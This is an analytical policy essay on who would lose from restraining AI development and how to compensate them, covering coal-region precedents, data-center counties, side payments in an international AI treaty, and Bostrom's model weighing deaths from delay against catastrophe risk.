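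Better evidence comes from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation*, which tracks what 22 federal programs paid out in each county. Where infrastructure funding rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between counties, the AfD's vote share was 0.23 points lower. Social Europe's *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands* adds that the effect was concentrated in the regions under the most pressure from industrial change, and that programs to promote democracy had no effect. But 0.23 points is very small next to the party's advantage in such regions. A study of 117 districts undergoing industrial restructuring, most of them in western Germany, found that the AfD did 3.7 points better there than elsewhere in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2021 (osna.fm's *AfD Gains in Regions Facing Economic Shift*).

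Slow spending may explain why German voters didn't warm to the policy after 2019. By 2024 the people of Spremberg had lived with the program for four years, and the states had finished almost none of their projects. Slow spending can't explain why Spain did better in 2019, since voters in both countries were still judging promises.

The length of the phase-out probably mattered too. Spain gave its mines little more than a year, which left opponents with little to save, and its main opposition party abstained when parliament voted on the law behind the agreement. Germany's exit runs until 2038, so a party can campaign on keeping the plants open over several elections, and the AfD made coal a central issue.

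German coal workers also have strong unions, so union involvement alone isn't enough. Spanish unions went further and recommended both the deal and the party that had signed it. They were also in a weak position because the subsidies were ending anyway, which let the government present itself as rescuing the towns. Lusatia's plants still supplied an important part of Germany's power, so residents could more easily blame the government for closing them.

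Older grievances may be the main reason for the AfD's overall strength. Lusatia had already lost most of its lignite jobs after German reunification in 1990, and many residents had little reason to believe that a second upheaval would go better. *Die Lausitz im Strukturwandel* (Haas 2020) draws on interviews in the region and discusses political and cultural reasons for the party's rise as well as economic ones. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Demokratiestützende Aspekte der Daseinsvorsorge* links the 2025 AfD vote and turnout across Germany to broadband, childcare and schooling. If that link is causal, some of the resentment in coal regions has little to do with coal, and a coal fund can reduce it only by fixing problems that existed before the phase-out.

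The AfD, which opposes the coal exit, could also end up deciding how to spend part of the compensation for it, because states choose their own projects. In September 2026 German politicians were discussing a possible AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt (Lausitzer Rundschau's *Mögliche AfD-Regierung in Sachsen-Anhalt*).

### Places that host or expect data centers

A data center might need over a thousand workers to build it but only a few dozen to run it. Many of the builders come from elsewhere and leave when the job ends. If a restraint stopped construction, much of the lost pay would have gone to people who live in other places, and aid for individual workers would reach them better than a regional fund.

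A county that hosts data centers would mainly lose tax revenue. The amount depends on whether the restraint lets existing sites keep replacing their equipment. Suppose a county taxes computers at 2% of their value each year, and a data center has $1 billion worth that lose a fifth of their original value annually. If the owner can't replace them, the county collects $20 million in the first year, then $16 million, $12 million, $8 million and $4 million. Over five years, that is $40 million less than it would collect if the owner kept the equipment up to date. Sanders' moratorium bill could have this effect, because it would forbid upgrades. Under a rule that only moved computing power from research to serving customers, the owner could keep buying chips and the county might lose very little.

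The federal government could replace lost tax revenue by formula, without asking counties to apply for project funding. Paying 200 such counties $40 million each over five years would cost $8 billion, about a fifth of what Germany has set aside for its coal regions. Payments could start in the year revenue fell and shrink over time, so that counties would adjust their budgets. A county that had waived its taxes to attract a data center would get less, because it would have less revenue to lose.

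Places that were only expecting a data center have a weaker claim, since they never had the revenue. Their claim is stronger if they borrowed money for a water line or a road because a developer had signed a contract, and the government could repay that debt if they took it on before talks about a restraint began.

Some residents would welcome a halt because they object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, and their homes might be worth more without a data center next door. A farmer who was about to sell land to the developer would lose heavily, and could be furious even if the town's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But few places have built their identity around data centers as Spremberg did around coal. Most would probably need much less compensation for a restraint than for the closure of a coal mine.

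The politics could still be difficult. Spanish unions and companies signed when their industry was already failing, whereas a halt to AI construction would interrupt a boom, and people would know whom to blame. The hardest cases may be towns that were promised a data center on the site of a closed coal plant or factory, because they would lose their replacement industry before it arrived. A new grant program that took four years to finish its first few projects would probably not calm anyone there. Repaying the town's debts within months and bringing local unions into the talks before the halt was announced would be more likely to help.

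## Payments between countries

Congress can order every American AI company to stop training larger models, and it can compensate those who lose from the order, but it has no authority over companies in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead at about seven months.

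The pause might gain somewhat more time than that, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. AI Futures assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that these figures imply about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that, partly for this reason, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

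The restraints that AI Futures proposed include a monthly risk ceiling and a delay before companies can use new models in research. In Gan's simulation, these two restraints reduce the risk from the leader's own models but raise the risk for the world. They slow the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous, so a follower that is still racing can catch up. A country that restrains itself therefore has a strong reason to get others to join, and may be willing to pay them.

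### The smallest payment that works

Suppose country A is ahead of country B in AI. Each country values sharing control of the technology at 100, winning the race at 160, losing it at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and A has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If both stop, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%.

Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 × 160 + 0.2 × 40) = 108.8 to A, and stopping together is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95.

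| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 108.8 | 51.2 |
| Both stop, no payment | 95 | 95 |
| Both stop, B pays A 13.8 | 108.8 | 81.2 |

A won't stop for free, but any payment above 13.8 makes joining better for it than staying out. B can afford up to 43.8. In general, the smallest payment is

(1 − p) × [wW + (1 − w)L] − (1 − q)S

where p is the chance of catastrophe if both race and q is the chance if both stop, w is the reluctant country's chance of winning, and W, L and S are the values of winning, losing and sharing.

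Suppose A stopped alone. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 18%, because B would still be racing, and A's chance of winning would fall to 10%. A's position would then be worth about 43, less than half of what it gets from racing.

In this example, the country that is behind pays the one that is ahead because it has more to gain from ending the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls, similarly finds that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join an agreement under plausible assumptions, and that the country behind could offer concessions if the leader would otherwise refuse.

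The price depends heavily on what A believes. If A thought that racing carried a 40% chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth only 81.6 to it and it would join for nothing. Good evidence about the danger could therefore save B a lot of money. A would also join for nothing if it put its chance of winning below about 66%. A penalty for staying out also lowers the price. If A would lose 10 in trade by refusing, the smallest payment that would get it to join falls from 13.8 to 3.8.

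Paying only the minimum would be unwise because each country must also pay to monitor the other. Gan finds that an agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter secret work costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With a payment of 14, A gains only 0.2, so almost any monitoring cost would lead it to withdraw. A payment of 28.8 leaves each country 15 better off.

Monitoring also has to become stricter during a pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can pull ahead faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's illustration, voluntary cooperation is possible for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but they suggest that spending a million dollars on making inspection cheaper might secure more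 restraint than paying it to a foreign government.

### Four earlier bargains

Governments have paid for restraint abroad before, with very mixed results.

| Bargain | Payment | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, from 1991 | More than $4 billion over three decades, to cover developing countries' extra costs | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, on a fixed timetable | Developing countries ended nearly all use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by 2010 |
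| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Two nuclear power reactors, plus 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was ready | Freeze plutonium production under inspection | The freeze lasted eight years; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Science centers in Moscow and Kyiv, from the mid-1990s | Research grants to former Soviet weapons scientists | Work on civilian projects | Tens of thousands took part; Russia left in 2015 |
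| Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT offer, 2007–2013 | Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion and received about $13 million | Leave about 850 million barrels of oil under a national park | Ecuador withdrew the offer, and drilling began in 2016 |

The Multilateral Fund worked almost exactly like the side payment in the example. China and India would not join the ozone treaty without money. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed on a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

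Giving up ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol was cheap, which helped. The treaty's fund covered only the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory, and the big chemical companies expected to profit from selling the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost. North Korea, by contrast, was giving up a route to nuclear weapons, which its rulers may have thought they needed to survive. AI looks more like the North Korean case, because a country that stops at today's models can't buy a harmless substitute for more advanced ones.

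The payers also need to be able to check whether the other side is complying. Few factories made CFCs, and scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down. In North Korea, inspectors could confirm that the reactor at Yongbyon was idle, but the United States concluded in 2002 that the country had a separate, secret program to enrich uranium. A large training run needs a data center that satellites can see, but research on better algorithms needs much less equipment and would be easier to hide.

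Only the ozone treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Its members could not trade CFCs, or many products containing them, with non-members, so each country that joined increased the trade the rest would lose by refusing. Nobody could punish a country for not contributing to Yasuní, and each donor had reason to wait for others to pay. Germany's development minister refused partly because other oil producers might ask for the same deal. Ecuador had promised to refund donors if it ever drilled, but this reassured too few of them.

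Ozone money was also more dependable because rich countries agreed on their shares for three years at a time. Congress repeatedly delayed the oil shipments to North Korea, and the first reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its first concrete until August 2002. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal first. Even so, the eight-year halt to plutonium production had some value, and the payers never had to hand over a finished reactor.

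The science centers are harder to judge, because a physicist with a civilian grant could still have sold advice in secret. The best evidence is probably *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing, but people who win grants may differ from others in ways a survey misses. In 2007, US government auditors found that a related American program had paid many people who had never claimed any weapons experience.

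Money went a long way in the 1990s because Russian scientists' pay had collapsed. No government could hire today's AI engineers so cheaply.

### When production moves elsewhere

Even if donors had paid Ecuador in full, they might have kept less oil in the ground than they paid for. The oil under Yasuní equaled about ten days of world consumption. Keeping it off the market would have raised the price slightly, so other producers would have drilled a little more.

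Bård Harstad analyzed this problem in *Buy Coal!* (2012). If a group of countries burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more, while if the group mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more. Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits that are only just worth mining and leave them untouched.

Suppose that at a price of p dollars per ton, buyers want 120 − p tons of coal and mines can profitably supply p tons, because each ton costs a dollar more to dig than the last. The price settles at $60, and the world burns 60 tons. If a group of countries pays the owners of the ten cheapest tons not to mine them, the price rises to $65, and five tons that were too expensive to mine become profitable. The world then burns 55 tons, so new mining offsets half of the cut. At the new price, the ten tons would have earned about $600 in profit, so the countries have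 to pay the owners about that much.

The group could instead buy the deposits that would have replaced the lost coal, the ten tons that cost between $55 and $65 to dig. The world would again burn 55 tons at a price of $65, but the owners would give up only about $50.

Something similar could happen if a treaty paid only American and Chinese companies to stop. Customers, investors and engineers would turn to companies in other countries, and the country in third place would have more to gain from continuing. Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would probably overtake the US and China within a couple of years unless the rules applied worldwide. By Harstad's reasoning, the treaty's members should pay likely entrants early, before they have built much and while they would accept little. Paying a country with cheap electricity and plans for a training center might be a better use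 of money than paying one of today's leaders.

But coal stays where it is, whereas a government that sells its right to train large models still has its engineers, who can move elsewhere. New developers can also appear, so the countries in a treaty could end up buying them out indefinitely. Advanced chips are a better target because only a handful of companies can make them.

### What the AI proposals offer

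The main incentive to join MIRI's draft treaty is access to chips. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations but could keep buying AI chips and running existing models under inspection. Officials would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade rules, but the penalty for staying out would be weaker at first because outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop these rentals too.

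The draft has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. The United States and China would pay for the treaty's staff. Reluctant countries could get access to AI infrastructure or help with security, and could face sanctions if these incentives failed. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a facility that was building superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, so the clusters would act as a deposit. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, but they think the danger of extinction is reason enough to do so and don't propose compensation.

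Chip owners would get somewhat more. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. An appendix on tracking chips suggests that governments buy some chips outright, subsidize electricity for owners who cooperate, and pay a reduced price for broken chips so that inspectors can confirm their destruction. These payments are meant to encourage owners to disclose their chips. The appendix rates them as very useful for clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, but gives them no role in domestic searches for clusters of 10,000 or more. The draft also mentions that the US government could seize chips if it paid compensation under the Constitution. The draft offers AI companies nothing for lost profits on models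 they could no longer train.

The treaty's articles mostly subject researchers to penalties, interviews and monitoring of where they work. The incentives appear in the commentary, which cites the Moscow science center as a model for helping researchers the treaty puts out of work. It also cites Project Overcast, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, a small fraction of the $3 trillion that the big technology companies have committed to future spending. This might be the best bargain available, provided inspectors could tell what those people were working on.

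Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is more generous to other countries. The United States and China pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, says China signs because it is losing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the deal as "an enforced tie". Other countries follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. Most of this wealth would not exist when those countries signed, so they would be accepting a promise from two governments that could easily ignore them later.

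AI companies would keep training and selling models in monitored data centers but would have to publish how they do it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that companies and countries behind the leaders would naturally catch up. Customers would gain from the competition. The leading companies might lose valuable trade secrets, and their shareholders would lose much of the profit they expect from staying ahead. The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

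In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes worldwide participation would be easy. One of its ideas is to put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. Friedman points out that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. They would presumably want a lot of money to host data centers that might be attacked.

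### Sharing benefits without feeding the race

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI leaders could offer other countries: inputs to AI such as chips and data, access to finished systems, or some of the profits. They could offer any of these on the condition that a country joins a safety agreement, much as countries have received help with nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. If the offer is credible, a country might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a small chance of winning the AI race.

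Each kind of payment affects the race differently. Chips and training methods make the recipient a stronger competitor if it leaves the deal. In the two-country example, if shared technology raised B's chance of winning from 20% to 35%, racing would be worth about 66 to B instead of 51. Access to a finished model is safer because the provider can cut it off, though the recipient may learn to copy the model. Cash has no direct effect on the race, but the recipient can use it to buy chips if someone will sell them.

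A payment that is easy to cut off is harder for the recipient to trust. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that came to rely on foreign AI and then lost access could be more vulnerable than if it had never accepted the offer. A recipient would do well to ask for something it could keep, such as power stations or trained staff, and the payer would be right to provide it in stages.

### Using trade to press China

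The United States could also threaten China with tariffs or tighter chip controls if it refused an agreement, and offer to relax them if it joined. If this worked, it would cost American taxpayers less than a payment, but China can retaliate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics and weapons need. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports. China is also building its own supply chain for AI chips, so American chip controls may give less leverage every year.

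If chip controls cut B's chance of winning from 20% to 10%, B becomes keener on a deal. But racing is then worth 118.4 to A, and the smallest payment A will accept rises from 13.8 to 23.4. Chip controls could therefore make the United States less willing to agree to a deal, even as they make China more willing.

The ozone treaty avoided much of this because its trade rules came from a large group of countries and covered a narrow set of goods. A threat to shut China out of trade in AI chips would be stronger if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined in making it, since all four have essential parts of the supply chain. China would also have to believe that the restrictions would end once it complied.

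### What money can't buy from a state

A payment divides the gain from an agreement, so it can't help if the parties see no gain to divide. Suppose A and B each believe they have an 80% chance of winning. They can't both be right, but each now values racing at 108.8 and stopping at 95. Each would therefore need at least 13.8 from the other to stop, and no transfer can satisfy both. The critique of Plan A suggests that China might be this confident. A reply from the plan's creators concedes that their argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

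Military advantage is especially hard to price, because a government that sells its lead in a decisive weapon may be unable to defend what it buys with the money. In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, aid, and assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

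The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the same limit. It offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that renounce the bomb, and it has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. The offer seems to have worked best on governments that didn't badly want nuclear weapons, but it was most important to win over the few that did.

Kokotajlo argues that a country's own AI might turn on it, whereas its own warheads are very unlikely to. This difference could make a deal easier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a leader who believed it would have a reason to stop without being paid, provided that the rival country stopped too. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in exchange for each other's restraint, and neither paid the other.

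Security is probably the most valuable thing to offer the leading powers. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits of AI with its competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe, but expect this to be politically difficult. Plan A would instead let each side destroy the other's data centers. Friedman thinks this could backfire, because a government that feared losing its data centers in a crisis would be tempted to strike first.

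## How many deaths delay could cost, and who bears them

People close to death can't wait for a better deal the way companies and governments can. Bostrom's paper, mentioned earlier, weighs the deaths a slowdown could cause against the danger from AI, counting only people alive today.

### Where the 97% comes from

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, so if no one ever builds one, nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would soon die without it.

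In the simplest version of the argument, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI ended aging, everyone would have the death risk of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

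(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The calculation also compares launching AI with never launching it, but most people would survive a short slowdown and still get the technology.

### Which deaths count

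About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. A one-year delay would result in that many deaths only if AI would have prevented all of them, including those from car crashes and wars. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay would result in 6.2 million deaths.

The time new treatments take to reach patients affects when the deaths from a delay occur more than how many there are. Suppose AI-designed treatments would take ten years to reach everyone and would then prevent half of all deaths. With a one-year delay, about 3 million more people would die in each of ten years. The total would be 31 million, the same as if everyone got the treatments immediately, but most of these deaths would occur after the slowdown had ended.

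Delay would cause fewer deaths if scientists would have found the same cures without more advanced AI, or if the slowdown doesn't restrict medical research. Under AI Futures' 70% rule, for example, drug companies could keep using existing models. But Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. Trials might also delay a superintelligence's cures, though in his model death rates drop as soon as the superintelligence launches.

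Delay could also save lives by reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. A one-year delay that cut the risk by one point would therefore, on average, save more people alive today than it lost, even if AI would have prevented every death that year.

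### How long to wait

In a fuller version of the model, safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous over time, so waiting has a benefit as well as a cost. Everyone faces a yearly death risk of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

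years, or immediately if this is negative. In other words, it pays to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%, which the risk reaches in eight months. He then adds three refinements, each on top of the last:

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Plus life twice as good | Plus risk aversion |
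|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |

Discounting means that people care less about years of life that are further away. The centuries that AI might add then count for much less, while the danger of dying at the launch counts almost in full, so the best delay is longer. If life after the launch is twice as good, there is more to gain from launching, and the best delay is shorter. Risk aversion here means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390, which makes people more reluctant to risk the life they have.

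Safety progress can favor an early launch if it is very fast, because the safety work is soon done, or very slow, because people would die waiting for almost no added safety. Even when progress is slow, people who discount the future enough would still wait. The choice of discount rate can matter a lot, as in the last row, where a 3% rate changes an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

People in the model also accept high risks. With all three refinements, a starting risk of 50%, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 20.6%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best time is when it has fallen to about 4%.

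A simplification in the model makes delay look worse than it is. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death risk of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is 0.76% (62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people), because most people are young and their deaths are decades away. Using 0.76% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years in the top row of the table, and from 2.6 years to 4.3 in the second. The 11-year figure would be slightly lower if the formula allowed for people getting older while they wait. The case for a delay of only months therefore depends partly on this simplification, although the 97% figure does not.

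### A short pause near the end

Bostrom argues that a pause helps safety most once a superintelligent system is ready to launch. Before superintelligence is close, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system is ready, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. He expects safety to improve very fast for a few months, then more slowly as researchers run out of easier problems.

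In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away and starts with a 50% risk of catastrophe. Safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year until then, which brings it down to 39%. During the first 0.3 years of a pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year, to 27%. Over the following year it falls by another quarter, to 20%. The 1.3-year pause removes 19 percentage points of risk, compared with 11 in the five years before it. After that, the risk again falls by only 5% a year, and launching is better than waiting.

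If people could also control how fast they reached that stage, they would do best in this scenario to skip the five years and go straight to the pause. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of getting there quickly and then pausing.

On this view, restraining AI too early causes just as many deaths per month of delay and adds less safety. But the burst of progress is an assumption, and nobody knows whether researchers could use a dangerous system to make that same system safer. It is also hard to tell what counts as early. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. If that forecast is right, a pause now would already be late. Christiano wants AI companies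 to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Safety tests would help decide when to end the pause. In the same scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, Bostrom compares a fixed pause with one that ends when the test results are good enough. Testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Because the launch comes early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, nobody can promise patients in advance how long they will wait.

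Danger during the pause is a reason to keep it short. Gan points out that existing AI systems can do harm while a company waits, so a month's delay is worth taking only if it removes more danger from later development than it adds in the meantime. A company can improve that balance by putting more of its computing power into safety research. In Bostrom's model, doubling ordinary death rates during the pause cuts the best delay from 9.4 months to 3.6 in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 20%. Falling death rates would lengthen it.

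### Who loses from a year's delay

The average hides large differences between people. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a chance x of killing everyone, and that waiting a year reduces this chance by d. A person whose own risk of dying during the year is m has to survive the wait first. Ignoring the value of the year itself, the delay improves that person's chance of reaching a world with the new medicine only if

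(1 − m)(1 − x + d) > 1 − x

or, rearranged, if d is greater than (1 − x)m/(1 − m). With x at 20%:

| Person | Risk of dying within the year | Smallest cut in AI risk that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person in their early twenties, rich country | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| World average | 0.76% | 0.6 points |
| American aged about 80 | 5% | 4.2 points |
| Patient with a one-in-four chance of dying | 25% | 27 points |

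The patient in the last row can't gain from the delay, because it could remove at most 20 percentage points of risk. In general, a year's delay can't help anyone whose chance of dying during that year is higher than the chance that the launch would kill everyone.

How many people lose from waiting depends on how fast safety improves. If a year of waiting cuts the 20% risk to 19.8%, only people whose yearly risk of death is below about 0.25% gain from it. Americans pass that level at around 40. If the year cuts the risk to 18%, the limit is 2.4%, which Americans reach in their early seventies. If it cuts the risk to 10%, the limit is 11%, and most people gain until their late eighties. Illness can make a person of any age lose from waiting, so a 30-year-old with an aggressive cancer may have as much reason to want speed as a 95-year-old.

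Bostrom argues that poor people also have more reason to want faster AI development, because they have less to lose and can expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years of life is smaller, because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom therefore thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness recommend, should accept a shorter delay.

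An opposing view of fairness holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that someone who lives past that age has already had a full life. On this view, young people would lose the most if a launch failed, while old people would gain little even if it succeeded. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure or ease. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and others deciding for the patients underestimated how much the patients valued that time. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living. But the patients were trading only their own time, so their answers don't show how much risk they would impose on everyone else to live longer.

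### Consent and future generations

The paper dismayed some people who had admired Bostrom's earlier work on preventing human extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, whose importance the earlier work had stressed. Haggstrom also thinks that most people's wishes are nothing like those the model assumes. Haggstrom guesses, plausibly, that people asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000 would be more likely to question the questioner's sanity than to answer 20%, or even 1%.

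Haggstrom mainly objects that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence.

A slowdown also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who die waiting. The usual answer is that old age would have killed them anyway, whereas a launch would expose everyone to a new danger, and most people do draw that distinction. The distinction is less clear if a government stops AI development that is already under way, because patients then lose something that was already coming. As with companies, a lot depends on whether people have a right to the technology or the public has a right not to be exposed to the risk.

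Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies would be no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, yet the first seems even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. The objection applies to the more cautious versions of the model too. A launch at a 20.6% risk would be equivalent to killing about 1.7 billion people so that the rest could live much longer.

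One can reply that the calculation only shows when life expectancy rises, not what is morally acceptable, and that killing a chosen group is different from allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Those replies are fair, but they also mean that the 97% doesn't measure how much risk a government should accept for its citizens.

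Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for living relatives to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a slower launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want a faster one for hers. Concern for people who haven't been born isn't offset in this way. Suppose that all future generations together count for as much as the 1,400 years each person alive today might gain. In the basic model with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay then grows from eight months to about seven years, provided that nothing else wipes out humanity first. Giving future generations more weight would make the best delay longer still.

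### How much safety a delay buys

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about d, the amount by which a delay reduces the risk. Some supporters of a pause think five well-timed years could halve it, while some opponents expect almost no effect. If the delay had no effect, everyone would lose, but if five years cut the risk from 50% to 25%, everyone with at least a two-in-three chance of surviving those years would gain. In the United States, that includes most people up to about age 80.

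Whether a slowdown helps dying patients also depends on the starting risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. AI Futures uses higher example figures, a 75% chance at full speed and 40% with its risk ceiling. On those figures, even a patient with a 50% chance of dying within a year would gain from a ceiling that delayed the new medicine by a year. The patient's chance of reaching the medicine would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, compared with 25% at full speed. People who think the risk is this high can therefore believe that a slowdown helps many of the dying too.

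A badly designed slowdown could raise the risk from AI. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI development into military programs, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended and leave no time to adapt.

A pause could also last much longer than intended. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that restarting would be hard. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it would have to cut the AI risk by about 4.3 percentage points, instead of 0.06, to be worthwhile for a healthy 22-year-old. That is slightly more than an 80-year-old needs from a pause that is sure to end.

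The 5% is only an illustration, and companies would still have strong reasons to resume once the law allowed it. But Bostrom describes how a pause could drag on even if everyone wanted it to end someday. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may be content to wait a few more decades. After those decades, their successors would have the same reason to wait.

### Who presses for speed

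In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with about four in ten of those under 30. This suggests something closer to the reverse, at least by age, of what people would want if they considered only their own chances of survival. In that case, the old and the sick would campaign for faster AI, and the young and healthy would want to slow it down. But the poll didn't ask about cures, so it is weak evidence of what older people would choose if they believed AI could save them.

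Many of them probably don't believe it. Bostrom notes that people may disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is or how good life would be afterward. They may also misjudge their own interests or hesitate to say something that sounds selfish.

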